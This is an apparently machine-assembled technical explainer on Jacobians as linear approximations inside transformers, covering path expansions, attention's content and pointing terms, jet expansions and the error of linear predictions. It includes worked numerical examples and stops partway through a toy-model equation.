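# Jacobians as linear approximations of transformer computation, and the Jacobian lens

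## What is a Jacobian between two points inside a transformer?

A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives that describes how each output of a function responds to a small change in each input. It gives the best linear approximation of the function near one point. Researchers use Jacobians to measure how a change in a transformer's internal state at one place alters its state at a later place. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current large language models. They are far from linear, so the approximation has limits, but researchers can multiply, decompose and average the matrices. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) built the best-known tool of this kind, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens averages Jacobians over many texts to describe an internal state in words.

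### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and the model then keeps one vector for every token position. These vectors make up the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back. The vector at a position encodes little beyond the identity of its token at the first layer, but by the last layer it encodes the model's prediction of the next token.

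A layer has two main components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head compares a query vector at the receiving position with a key vector at every position available to it, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of those positions' value vectors, which carry the content. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Normalisation steps rescale the vector to a standard size before each component acts on it. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

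The models discussed here predict text from left to right, so a causal mask sets the attention weight of every later position to zero. The computation at each position therefore depends only on that position and the ones before it.

### The matrix from source to target

Pick a source, which is a layer $\ell$ and a token position $t$, and a target at a later layer $L$ and position $t'$. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual-stream vector at the source and $d$ for its length, which papers usually call $d_{\text{model}}$. Once the text is fixed, the target vector is a function of the source vector, and the Jacobian collects its partial derivatives:

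$$J = \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times d}, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\,[h_{L,t'}]_i}{\partial\,[h_{\ell,t}]_j}.$$

Column $j$ describes how the target vector responds to a change in source coordinate $j$. Row $i$ is the gradient of target coordinate $i$, which lists its sensitivity to each source coordinate. The matrix is square because the residual stream has the same width at every layer.

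If the target position $t'$ is earlier than the source position $t$, the causal mask prevents the source from affecting the target, so every entry of the Jacobian is zero. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, therefore drop these terms when they sum derivatives over target positions. When the source and target are at the same position, the Jacobian of a single layer is $I + \partial f/\partial h$ (*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2026), where $I$ is the identity matrix and $f$ is the output that the layer adds to the stream. If the layer added nothing, it would pass every change through unchanged. Over several layers, the Jacobian sums the effects of every path from source to target.

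The use of the matrix lies in the first-order expansion. If $f$ stands for the computation from source to target, $h$ for the current source vector and $\delta$ for a small change to it, then

$$f(h+\delta) \approx f(h) + J\delta.$$

A function of two numbers is enough to see this at work. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 x_2,\; x_1^2 + x_2)$ and take the point $h = (2, 3)$, where $f(h) = (6, 7)$. The derivatives there are

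$$J = \begin{pmatrix} x_2 & x_1 \\ 2x_1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the change $\delta = (0.1, -0.1)$, the product $J\delta$ is $(0.1, 0.3)$, so the linear prediction is $(6.1, 7.3)$. The true value is $(6.09, 7.31)$, an error of 0.01 in each coordinate. For a change ten times larger, $\delta = (1, -1)$, the prediction is $(7, 10)$ and the true value is $(6, 11)$, so the error is a hundred times larger. Differentiability guarantees only that the error shrinks faster than the change does. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, defines differentiability by this property.

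The matrix also depends on the point at which it is computed. At $(0, 3)$ the same function has the Jacobian with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the second input no longer has any first-order effect on the first output. Attention involves products similar to $x_1 x_2$, since it multiplies weights computed from the residual stream by content computed from the same stream. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, shows a similar dependence in very small networks. When the input pushes a unit into the flat part of its activation function, the unit's derivative with respect to the input shrinks, and the ranking of the important units changes with it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, stress that a transformer's Jacobian describes the effect of perturbations only near the state at which it was computed.

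### What it costs to compute

Automatic differentiation, which is also used to train neural networks, is used to compute these matrices. It applies the chain rule to each operation that a program runs, and it has two modes. Forward mode starts from a direction $v$ at the source and carries it through the operations in order, giving $Jv$ at the target. Reverse mode first runs the model and stores the intermediate values, then works backwards from a direction $u$ at the target, giving $J^\top u$ at the source.

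A forward-mode pass on a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns one column of the matrix, and a backward pass on such a vector returns one row, as *Efficient Differentiable Programming in a Functional Array-Processing Language* (2018) explains. In the example above, a forward-mode pass from $(1, 0)$ gives the column $(3, 4)$, and a backward pass from $(1, 0)$ gives the row $(3, 2)$. Each pass returns $d$ of the matrix's $d^2$ entries, so the full matrix takes $d$ passes in either mode. The Llama and OLMo models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* have $d = 4{,}096$, so one Jacobian has about 16.8 million entries and takes 4,096 passes to compute.

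Forward mode needs fewer passes when a function has many more outputs than inputs, and reverse mode needs fewer when it has many more inputs than outputs. For a square Jacobian, both need the same number, so the choice depends more on what else each pass computes. A backward pass from one target coordinate produces the matching row for every earlier layer and position, so $d$ passes cover all sources for that target. Forward mode covers all targets for one source in $d$ passes. Reverse mode uses more memory because it needs the stored intermediate values, although a program can discard some of them and recompute them during the backward pass.

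Gurnee and colleagues run one backward pass per output dimension and place the 1 at every target position simultaneously. This saves a lot of computation, but each result is a sum over target positions, so it doesn't show which later position was affected. Ostrow and colleagues kept the positions separate, computing exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead. They used four open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and eight positions in each of 96 texts, which gave 768 matrices per model.

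Storage becomes a problem even for short texts. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions in which the target does not precede the source. At $d = 4{,}096$ and four bytes per number, the matrices for a single pair of layers would fill about 550 gigabytes. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of how a model's states evolve during step-by-step reasoning, rules out the full-sequence matrix for this reason and computes Jacobians locally, one component of a layer at a time.

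### Reducing the matrix to a sensitivity map

Sixteen million numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so most studies compress them. The crudest method keeps one number per pair of positions, usually the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the example matrix it is $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.48$. A grid of these norms, with sources on one axis and targets on the other, shows which earlier tokens a later state is sensitive to. *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models* (2020) made an early map of this sort for attention layers. It compared gradient norms for neighbouring tokens, syntactically related tokens and tokens that were neither, and found that sensitivity to the last group was negligible. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) computes the norms for pairs of input and output positions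 in language models. It reports that the norm of the block linking a position to itself was above zero at every position sampled, in every model.

Using attention weights to map influence between positions takes less compute, but a weight gives only a position's share of the mixture of value vectors. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) differentiates an attention output with respect to an earlier position and finds a term that multiplies the attention weight by the difference between that position's value vector and the current mixture. If the two are equal, shifting more weight to the position doesn't change the output, however large its weight already is. The Jacobian's norm accounts for this, but it discards the direction of the effect, and a large norm can reflect changes that don't affect the prediction under study.

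A researcher interested in a particular effect can multiply the Jacobian by a direction, which takes less compute than finding the full matrix and is more informative. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector of one token minus that of another. If the target is the last layer and the derivative includes the final normalisation, $J^\top u$ is the source direction that most increases the gap between the two tokens' scores. Computing it takes one backward pass, while the full Jacobian takes $d$. In the two-dimensional example, $u = (1, -1)$ picks out the difference between the two outputs, and $J^\top u = (-1, 1)$. Raising $x_1$ therefore shrinks the difference, and raising $x_2$ widens it by the same amount. The product $Jv$ gives the effect on the target of a chosen change $v$ at the source, such as a direction thought to represent a concept.

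If no direction is chosen in advance, the singular value decomposition $J = U\Sigma V^\top$ can be used to find one. The columns of $V$, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions at the source. $J$ maps each of them to the direction at the target given by the matching column of $U$, and scales it by the matching singular value on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. A change of fixed size has the largest effect along the leading right singular vector, the one with the largest singular value. For the example matrix, the singular values are about 5.40 and 0.93, so a small step along $(0.92, 0.38)$ grows more than fivefold, while an equal step along $(-0.38, 0.92)$ shrinks slightly.

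Ostrow and colleagues interpret singular values as growth rates. Over $T$ layers, a singular value $s$ corresponds to an exponent of $\frac{1}{T}\log s$ per layer, which physicists use to describe how disturbances grow in a dynamical system. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) applies the singular value decomposition to an averaged Jacobian of the model Gemma-2-2B to separate directions that strongly affect later computation from those that have little effect on it. Training appears to produce this structure, since *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) found that the singular vectors of Jacobians at different layers and tokens line up in trained models and generally do not in untrained ones.

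Power iteration finds the leading vector without forming the full matrix. It starts from any direction $v$, computes $Jv$, then $J^\top(Jv)$, rescales the result to unit length and repeats. On the example matrix, starting from $(1, 0)$, two rounds give a vector within a thousandth of the answer. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) applies this method to the image generator Stable Diffusion, where forming the matrix would be impractical. It estimates $Jv$ by running the network at two slightly shifted states and taking the difference, and computes the $J^\top$ step with a backward pass.

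### In what sense a derivative is causal

Comparing two shifted runs is an experiment that shows what the derivative means. We run the model on a text up to the source layer, add a tiny amount $\varepsilon v$ to the vector at position $t$, leave that layer's other vectors unchanged, and let the remaining layers compute. We then divide the resulting change at the target by $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, this ratio becomes $Jv$. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "first-order causal effect". It is causal because the experimenter sets the state instead of waiting for it to vary. Two directions in the residual stream may vary together across texts because both depend on the same word, even though only one affects later layers. A predictor fitted to recorded states could rely on either direction, but the derivative along the one with no effect is zero.

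A Jacobian describes the effect of infinitesimal changes, but interpretability experiments often remove a direction or replace it with another. For example, a unit on the flat part of its activation function has a derivative near zero, yet switching it off could change the output a good deal.

The Jacobian is also specific to one context. All the tokens are held fixed, as are the internal states at earlier tokens, but the internal states at later tokens may change. The derivative therefore omits an effect that can occur during ordinary generation, when a changed state could lead the model to produce a different word and so alter everything after it. Studies differ in how much context their Jacobians include. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* passes the last token's vector through an isolated copy of each layer, so its matrices describe how the layer acts on a token with no others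 present. Ostrow and colleagues compute their Jacobians from whole passages, so attention to the surrounding text contributes to every entry.

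## How does one matrix add up all the paths between two positions?

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is a product of matrices, one per layer. Multiplying out this product gives a sum with one term for each path from source to target through particular attention heads, MLPs and skip connections.

### From a product to a sum

Start with a single position and ignore the others. Attention and the MLP each add their own update to the stream, so each counts as a separate sublayer with the Jacobian $I + A$, where $A$ is the derivative of its update at the current state. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, which carries the vector past the sublayer, and $A$ represents the route through it. For two sublayers in a row, the chain rule gives

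$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1.$$

A change can skip both sublayers, pass through only the first, pass through only the second, or pass through both in order. Every further sublayer doubles the number of terms, because each existing path can now go through it or around it. With $n$ sublayers, the product $(I+A_n)\cdots(I+A_1)$ has $2^n$ terms, one for each subset of sublayers a path can use. A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayers and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ paths at a single position. Automatic differentiation doesn't need to list them, because a backward pass multiplies a vector by one factor after another. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of sublayers rather than the number of paths.

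Most of these paths may contribute very little. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) rewrote residual networks as collections of paths and found that in a network with 110 layers, most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. To sample a path, they ran the network forward as usual. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through the update at randomly chosen blocks and only through the skip connection at the rest. *On residual network depth* (2025) credits this view with explaining why gradients don't vanish in very deep networks, since short paths stay trainable even when the gradient through long ones shrinks.

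A toy calculation shows why short paths can dominate. Suppose the stream has one dimension and every $A$ multiplies a change by 0.1. With 64 sublayers, more paths go through 32 sublayers than any other number, but each of these contributes only $10^{-32}$. Although paths through five or six sublayers are much rarer, they contribute the most to the sum.

### Two positions, worked by hand

Attention lets a path move to a later position. To include this, stack the vectors of all positions into one long vector, so that each layer's Jacobian becomes a grid of blocks with one block for each pair of positions. Multiplying two such grids sums over the position in the middle. Over $L$ layers, the block from position $t$ to position $t'$ is

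$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{0,t}} = \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{L-1,k_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{1,k_1}}{\partial h_{0,t}},$$

where $k_\ell$ is the position that the path has reached after layer $\ell$. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use this expression to measure how much a model mixes information between tokens. The causal mask allows a path to stay where it is or move to a later position, but never to go back. Even so, 32 layers and a gap of ten tokens allow about 1.1 billion sequences of positions. Each of those splits further, because the heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs, so a step between two positions can go through any of them.

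The smallest useful example has a one-dimensional stream, two positions and two layers. Let the layers have the Jacobians

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Columns stand for sources and rows for targets, and the zeros come from the causal mask. The 1.5 in the first layer combines a skip connection worth 1 with an update worth 0.5 at the same position. The 0.3 is the effect of attention from position 2 to position 1, which carries a change forward. In the second layer, attention carries 0.8 across, and position 2 has a local update worth 0.2. The second layer acts last, so it goes on the left:

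$$J_2J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 1.56 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cross-position entry, 1.56, is the sum of four paths. The last column of the table gives their values when the second layer's attention carries −0.24 across instead of 0.8.

| In layer 1 | In layer 2 | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connection at position 1 | Attention carries it to position 2 | 0.8 | −0.24 |
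| Local update at position 1 | Attention carries it to position 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | −0.12 |
| Attention carries it to position 2 | Skip connection at position 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attention carries it to position 2 | Local update at position 2 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | Total | 1.56 | 0 |

### What the total leaves out

After the change, the Jacobian entry is exactly zero although all four paths are still active. The zero correctly describes how a small change at position 1 affects position 2, but it doesn't mean the two positions are unconnected. Switching off attention in the second layer raises the entry to 0.36, and switching it off in the first layer instead lowers the entry to −0.36.

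A nonzero total is just as ambiguous. The entry would be the same if the first layer did nothing and attention in the second layer carried 1.56 across, but one path would then account for all of it.

In a real model each term is a matrix, so two paths can cancel for one source direction and reinforce each other for another. The block then has a sizeable norm even though a change along one source direction has no effect. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes components that could produce such cancellation. The output weights of some MLP neurons point almost opposite to their input weights, so these neurons may read information from the stream and write its negative. Some attention heads that mostly attend to their own position have a similar structure. The paper suggests that these components delete information to free up space. If so, the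 path through such a component would cancel the skip connection around it. This evidence comes mainly from the weights and the paper treats it as a hint, so it doesn't show how often large paths cancel on real text.

Theoretical bounds can also fail to show cancellation. Barbero and colleagues bound the size of the Jacobian by adding positive contributions from all paths. In the altered example, the sizes of the four paths add up to 0.72, but the true effect is zero.

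Researchers can recover part of the missing information by blocking the gradient at a chosen component. In the altered example, blocking the second layer's attention during the backward pass gives 0.36, the subtotal for the two paths that move between the positions in the first layer. Each subtotal requires another backward pass. Attribution graphs keep the individual links separate for a single prompt.

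A complete list of paths isn't enough to predict the effect of removing one, because each $A$ is a derivative at the state that all the earlier paths produced together. In the two-position example the matrices are constants, so removing one path doesn't change the others. But in a transformer, removing a head changes the state that later layers receive, and so changes their derivatives. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* about the gradient paths of Veit and colleagues, which they regard as components of a derivative, not as independent computations that run from input to output.

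### Content and pointing in attention

In the example, 0.3 and 0.8 each combined the two ways that attention can pass on a change. The change can alter the content that a head moves or where the head attends.

Take one head at the target position and a source at an earlier position $t$. Let $h_m$ be the vector that the head receives from position $m$ after normalisation. The matrices $V$ and $K$ turn it into a value and a key, and $q$ is the query at the target. The head's output is the mixture

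$$o = \sum_m a_m V h_m, \qquad a_m = \text{softmax}_m\!\left(\frac{q^\top K h_m}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $a_m$ is the attention weight on position $m$ and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors.

Now add a small change $\delta$ to $h_t$. The value at $t$ changes by $V\delta$, which adds $a_tV\delta$ to the mixture. The score of position $t$ also changes, by $\sigma = q^\top K\delta/\sqrt{d_k}$. The softmax then raises $a_t$ by $a_t(1-a_t)\sigma$ and lowers every other weight $a_m$ by $a_ma_t\sigma$, so that the weights still sum to one. Together these shifts add $a_t\sigma(Vh_t - o)$ to the mixture. The Jacobian contains both effects:

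$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial h_t} = a_t\left[\,V + (Vh_t - o)\,\frac{q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\right].$$

The first term inside the brackets is the content term. The second is the pointing term, which has rank one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. It responds only to the part of a change that lies along $K^\top q$, and it can only move the output towards or away from $Vh_t$. To get the effect on the residual stream, we multiply on the left by the head's output matrix and on the right by the Jacobian of the normalisation step.

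Freezing attention means treating the weights $a_m$ as constants when taking derivatives. This removes the pointing term and leaves $a_tV$, which can have the wrong sign. Suppose a head divides its attention between two earlier positions whose vectors are the single numbers 1 and 4, and that $V$, $K$, $q$ and $d_k$ all equal 1. The scores are then 1 and 4, so the first position gets a weight of 0.047 and the output is 3.86. The content term for the first position is 0.047 and the pointing term is −0.136, for a total of −0.088. Raising the 1 slightly lowers the output because it draws attention away from the 4, but the derivative with frozen attention is positive.

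If the source and target are at the same position, a change also alters the query, and therefore every position's score. Freezing attention drops this query part as well. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026) derive the query, key and value parts for a traffic-forecasting model in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, and *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar decomposition.

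Several theoretical studies accept this loss to get simpler formulas. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) assumes that attention weights don't depend on the values, and Barbero and colleagues don't differentiate through the softmax either. The assumption is easiest to defend before training. Queries and keys have no learned relationship yet, so a head spreads its attention almost evenly over the available positions.

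*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the pointing term vanishes in this case, and sums the remaining paths exactly. Its model leaves out MLPs. With three positions, two layers and equal weight on attention and the skip connection, the last position's sensitivities to the three inputs are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The many paths through intermediate positions add to the first input's influence, and the skip connection adds to the last input's, so the middle input has the least. For an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers, ranking positions by the formula gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by measured Jacobian norms. Chowdhury presents the formula as a baseline and doesn't assume that the pointing term stays negligible after training.

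The error from freezing attention in a trained model depends on how a head distributes its attention. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) bound how strongly attention weights respond to changes in the scores. The response is largest when two positions share the attention equally. It approaches zero when one position gets nearly all the attention, or when the head spreads it evenly over many positions. An even spread doesn't reduce the relative error for a single source, though, because the content term shrinks along with the weight $a_t$. Similarly, the head in the numerical example gives about 95% of its attention to one position, yet freezing still reverses the sign for the other.

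Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that freezing attention doesn't change the qualitative results of the Jacobian lens. But they average their matrices over many texts, and the pointing terms might partly cancel because the direction of $Vh_t - o$ varies from text to text. Their result is therefore weak evidence that freezing attention would matter little on a single prompt.

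### Path expansion in small transformers

Elhage and colleagues applied the path sum to transformers and introduced frozen attention. They studied models with one or two layers of attention, no MLPs and no normalisation. In their thought experiment, the model runs twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so the path sum describes the model's output as well as its derivative.

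For one layer, they write the model as a product of the embedding, the attention layer and the unembedding, and then multiply it out:

$$T = \text{Id}\otimes W_UW_E + \sum_h A^h\otimes W_UW_{OV}^hW_E.$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The matrix $A^h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ between all pairs of positions, and $W_{OV}^h$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The symbol $\otimes$ pairs a matrix that acts across positions with one that acts on each position's vector. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, and it can only express which words tend to follow others. Each other term copies information from an earlier token through one head.

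A second layer adds terms for pairs of heads, in which a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls these pairs virtual attention heads, because each pair has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$. Two layers with 12 heads each give one direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 virtual heads.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much the virtual heads matter by removing paths by length. They kept the attention patterns fixed in every run. In the first, they saved each head's output but added nothing to the stream, so only the direct path reached the prediction. In the next, they added the saved outputs, which brought in the single-head paths, and saved new outputs for the run after that. The difference in prediction error between successive runs gives the contribution of each path length. Virtual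 heads contributed little in the two-layer model, and the single-head paths through the second layer mattered most.

That test covers only the movement of content. The model's most interesting behaviour depended on which positions the heads attended to. Suppose that "Mrs Lee" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "Lee" also records that "Mrs" came before. In the second layer, this information makes the key at "Lee" match the query at the later "Mrs", so a head there attends to "Lee" and raises the score of "Lee" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues call such second-layer heads induction heads, and found that they work even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

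With attention frozen, the derivative includes the copying of "Lee" but leaves out the effect of the first "Mrs" on the match, even though replacing that word could destroy the prediction. The full Jacobian can also fail to show this effect, because if the second head gives almost all its attention to "Lee", then $Vh_t - o$ is close to zero and so is the pointing term.

### Separating paths in nonlinear networks

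If attention isn't frozen, or if MLPs are included, the output is no longer a sum of separate path contributions. In a network with two blocks, the second block receives $x_0 + x_1$, where $x_0$ is the embedding and $x_1$ is the output of the first block. A nonlinear function of that sum doesn't split into a function of $x_0$ plus a function of $x_1$. Jet Expansions, a method from Chen and colleagues, splits the function approximately and keeps track of the remainder.

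A jet is a Taylor expansion treated as an object in its own right. The $k$-th order jet of a function $f$ at a base point $x_0$ is the polynomial

$$J^kf(x_0)(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_{j=1}^k \frac{1}{j!}D^jf(x_0)(x-x_0)^{\otimes j},$$

where $D^jf$ contains the $j$-th derivatives. For $k=1$ this is the linear approximation that uses the Jacobian. To split $f(x_0+x_1)$, the method takes one jet at $x_0$ and another at $x_1$, evaluates both at the sum, and combines them with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Each weighted jet then counts as the contribution of one path. The method puts the difference from the true value in a remainder.

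For instance, take $f(x) = x^2$ with inputs 1 and 2, so the true output is $f(1 + 2) = 9$. At 3, the first-order jet centered at 1 gives 5 and the one centered at 2 gives 8. Weighting them equally gives 6.5, which leaves a remainder of 2.5. Putting all the weight on the second jet reduces the remainder to 1.

Applying the split at the second block and again at the output gives four paths for the two-block network: one around both blocks, one through each block alone, and one through both. Repeating the split in a network with $L$ blocks gives up to $2^L$ paths. Without using a dataset, a researcher can choose a short path, such as embedding to MLP to unembedding, and evaluate it for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a table showing which tokens the path promotes after each token.

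Chen and colleagues used such tables to examine whether chat training had removed toxic associations from Llama-2-7B. The total score of toxic word pairs fell by only about 2% after the training, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, while the model's score on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic text, fell from 21.25 to 0. They concluded that the training had hidden the toxic knowledge without erasing it. Prompting tests gave this some support, since the toxicity rate fell from 38% to 23% without a prompt but only from 88% to 84% on the hardest prompts from another benchmark. But the tables cover only pairs of words and leave most of the model's computation in the remainder. Training that changed how the model uses longer contexts might barely affect the tables, so a stable total is weak evidence on its own.

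In tests on individual sentences, Chen and colleagues compared the summed paths with the model's actual logits and found average cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 1. A close match supports the total but not necessarily how it is divided among the paths. For example, a ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If it is applied to the sum of two inputs, 3 and 1, the jets at 3 and at 1 both predict the correct output, 4. Any weighted average of the two jets is therefore also 4, whether the first path gets all the credit, half of it or none.

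## How large a change can the linear approximation predict?

A linear prediction is exact if the Jacobian stays the same between the old state and the new one. In a transformer the Jacobian changes along the way, and curvature measures how fast it changes. The error is at most half the largest curvature times the square of the change's size, so it is negligible for very small changes but can exceed the prediction for large ones.

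### Where the error comes from

Move from $h$ to $h+\delta$ in a straight line and add up the effects of all the small steps. This gives the true effect exactly:

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) = \int_0^1 J(h+s\delta)\,\delta\; ds.$$

The true effect is therefore $\delta$ multiplied by the average of the Jacobians along the line. The linear approximation replaces this average with $J(h)$, the Jacobian at the starting point. Suppose the Jacobian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A fraction $s$ of the way along, it differs from $J(h)$ by at most $Ls\|\delta\|$. Multiplying by $\delta$ brings in another factor of $\|\delta\|$, and the average of $s$ from 0 to 1 is one half, so

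$$\|f(h+\delta) - f(h) - J\delta\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}L\|\delta\|^2.$$

Making the change ten times larger can thus make the error a hundred times larger, as in the two-dimensional example at the start. The predicted effect $J\delta$ grows only tenfold, so the relative error grows about tenfold. The relative error also depends on the direction of the change, because where $J\delta$ is small, the curvature term can exceed it even for a modest change.

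Researchers can't always reduce the error by choosing a smaller change. To ablate a direction $v$ of unit length, they subtract the activation's whole component along it, so the change is $\delta = -(v^\top h)\,v$, and the activation $h$ determines its size. A Jacobian that is exact at $h$ can still mispredict the effect of the ablation, because the Jacobian changes between $h$ and $h + \delta$.

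### Two ways to mispredict an ablation

Saturation is the simpler case. Suppose an attention head attends to two positions, and one scores 5 higher than the other. With two positions, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the difference, so the favoured position has a weight of $\text{sigmoid}(5) = 0.993$. The slope there is $0.9933 \times 0.00669 \approx 0.0066$. If we lower the favoured score by 10, the linear approximation predicts that the weight changes by −0.066. The weight actually falls to 0.007, a change of −0.987.

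| Score lowered by | Predicted change in weight | True change | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.007 | −0.011 | 41% |
| 2 | −0.013 | −0.041 | 67% |
| 5 | −0.033 | −0.493 | 93% |
| 10 | −0.066 | −0.987 | 93% |

The slope is steepest when the two scores are equal, where it is 0.25, about 38 times its value at the starting point. Adding higher derivatives doesn't fix the prediction. With the second derivative, the predicted change is −0.39. With the third, it is −1.46, which is impossible for a weight that starts at 0.993 and can't go below zero. The full Taylor series around 5 converges only for changes smaller than about 5.9. The error bound holds but isn't much use, because the sigmoid's largest curvature is 0.096, which allows an error of up to 4.8.

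The induction head that attends to "Lee" can be saturated in the same way. Its derivative then doesn't show that erasing the match with the first "Mrs" could move the attention elsewhere.

Redundancy causes a different failure. Let $y = \min(1, a+b)$ with $a = b = 1$. A network can compute this function with a single ReLU, as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$. The sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input has no effect and both derivatives are zero. But setting both inputs to zero takes $y$ from 1 to 0. Setting only one to zero leaves $y$ at 1, so an experimenter who ablates one input at a time will also conclude that neither matters.

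The curvature at the starting point is also zero. The function is nonlinear only at the kink where $a+b=1$, which can't be detected from derivatives of any order at $(1,1)$. The integral above still gives the right answer. On the straight line from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, both derivatives are 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so each averages one half and the total effect is −1. Some attribution methods correct for saturation by averaging derivatives this way.

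### Error across one layer

The most direct measurement of how common such failures are in a trained model concerns a single layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how each layer responds to the update that the previous layer added to the residual stream. In five of the seven open model families they examined, including Llama 3, OLMo and Gemma, a layer's update tends to point partly against the previous one. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring updates was about −0.2. They used the Jacobian of a layer's update, excluding the skip connection, to find which directions the layer reverses, and checked how far this matrix could predict the layer's response.

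Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B. Let $a$ be the previous layer's update at one token, and let $b(\Delta)$ be the next layer's update when its input shifts by $\Delta$. They set $\Delta = \alpha a$ and measured the relative error

$$\text{err} = \frac{\|b(\alpha a) - b(0) - \alpha Ja\|}{\|b(\alpha a) - b(0)\|}.$$

Across 46 randomly chosen cases in which the layer was opposing the previous update, the error was consistently around 5% for $|\alpha| < 0.1$. The listed values of $\alpha$ are multiples of 0.1, so this figure presumably describes the smallest steps, which are a tenth of what one layer writes at one token. Removing the previous layer's update entirely means setting $\alpha = -1$. If the absolute error grew exactly with the square of the change, it would be something like half of the true effect at $\alpha = -1$.

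Another experiment by Patrawala and colleagues looks more favourable to long-range prediction, but doesn't establish that it works. They varied $\alpha$ from −1 to 1 and found that the cosine similarity between $a$ and the next layer's update changed almost linearly. With $\alpha = -1$ the similarity became positive, most strongly in early layers, so the next layer partly restored what was missing. The opposition began to weaken only when $\alpha$ exceeded about 2, which they suggest may be due to saturation. The cosine similarity can change linearly even if the rest of the update vector doesn't, and its slope needn't match the one the Jacobian predicts.

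The Jacobian helps explain the opposition. A layer opposes a change $\Delta$ if $\Delta^\top J\Delta$ is negative. Only the symmetric part of $J$, $\frac{1}{2}(J+J^\top)$, affects this product, so the layer opposes changes along the symmetric part's eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. About 3,000 of its 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty eigenvectors that contributed most to the previous update. The eigenvalues of these fifty clustered near −1 and near 0.5 in cases with opposition, and near zero in cases without it.

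An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels what the skip connection carries along that direction, which is the kind of deletion that Elhage and colleagues suspected from the weights. This cancellation also makes the 5% figure harder to interpret, because a small relative error in the layer's update can be a very large relative error in the residual stream. Along such a direction, the skip connection contributes 1 and the layer contributes −1, so the predicted change in the stream is zero. If the layer's response is 5% weaker than predicted, the actual change is 0.05.

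### Error across many layers

A prediction that spans several layers multiplies their Jacobians and accumulates their errors. Write $\delta_k$ for the true change entering layer $k$, $J_k$ for that layer's Jacobian with the skip connection included, and $r_k$ for its linearisation error. Then

$$\delta_{k+1} = J_k\delta_k + r_k(\delta_k).$$

Each error joins the stream as a further change, which later layers can shrink or amplify. A one-dimensional toy model makes the growth visible. Let every layer apply

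$$g(x) = x + 0.2\,x(1-x)(2x-1).$$

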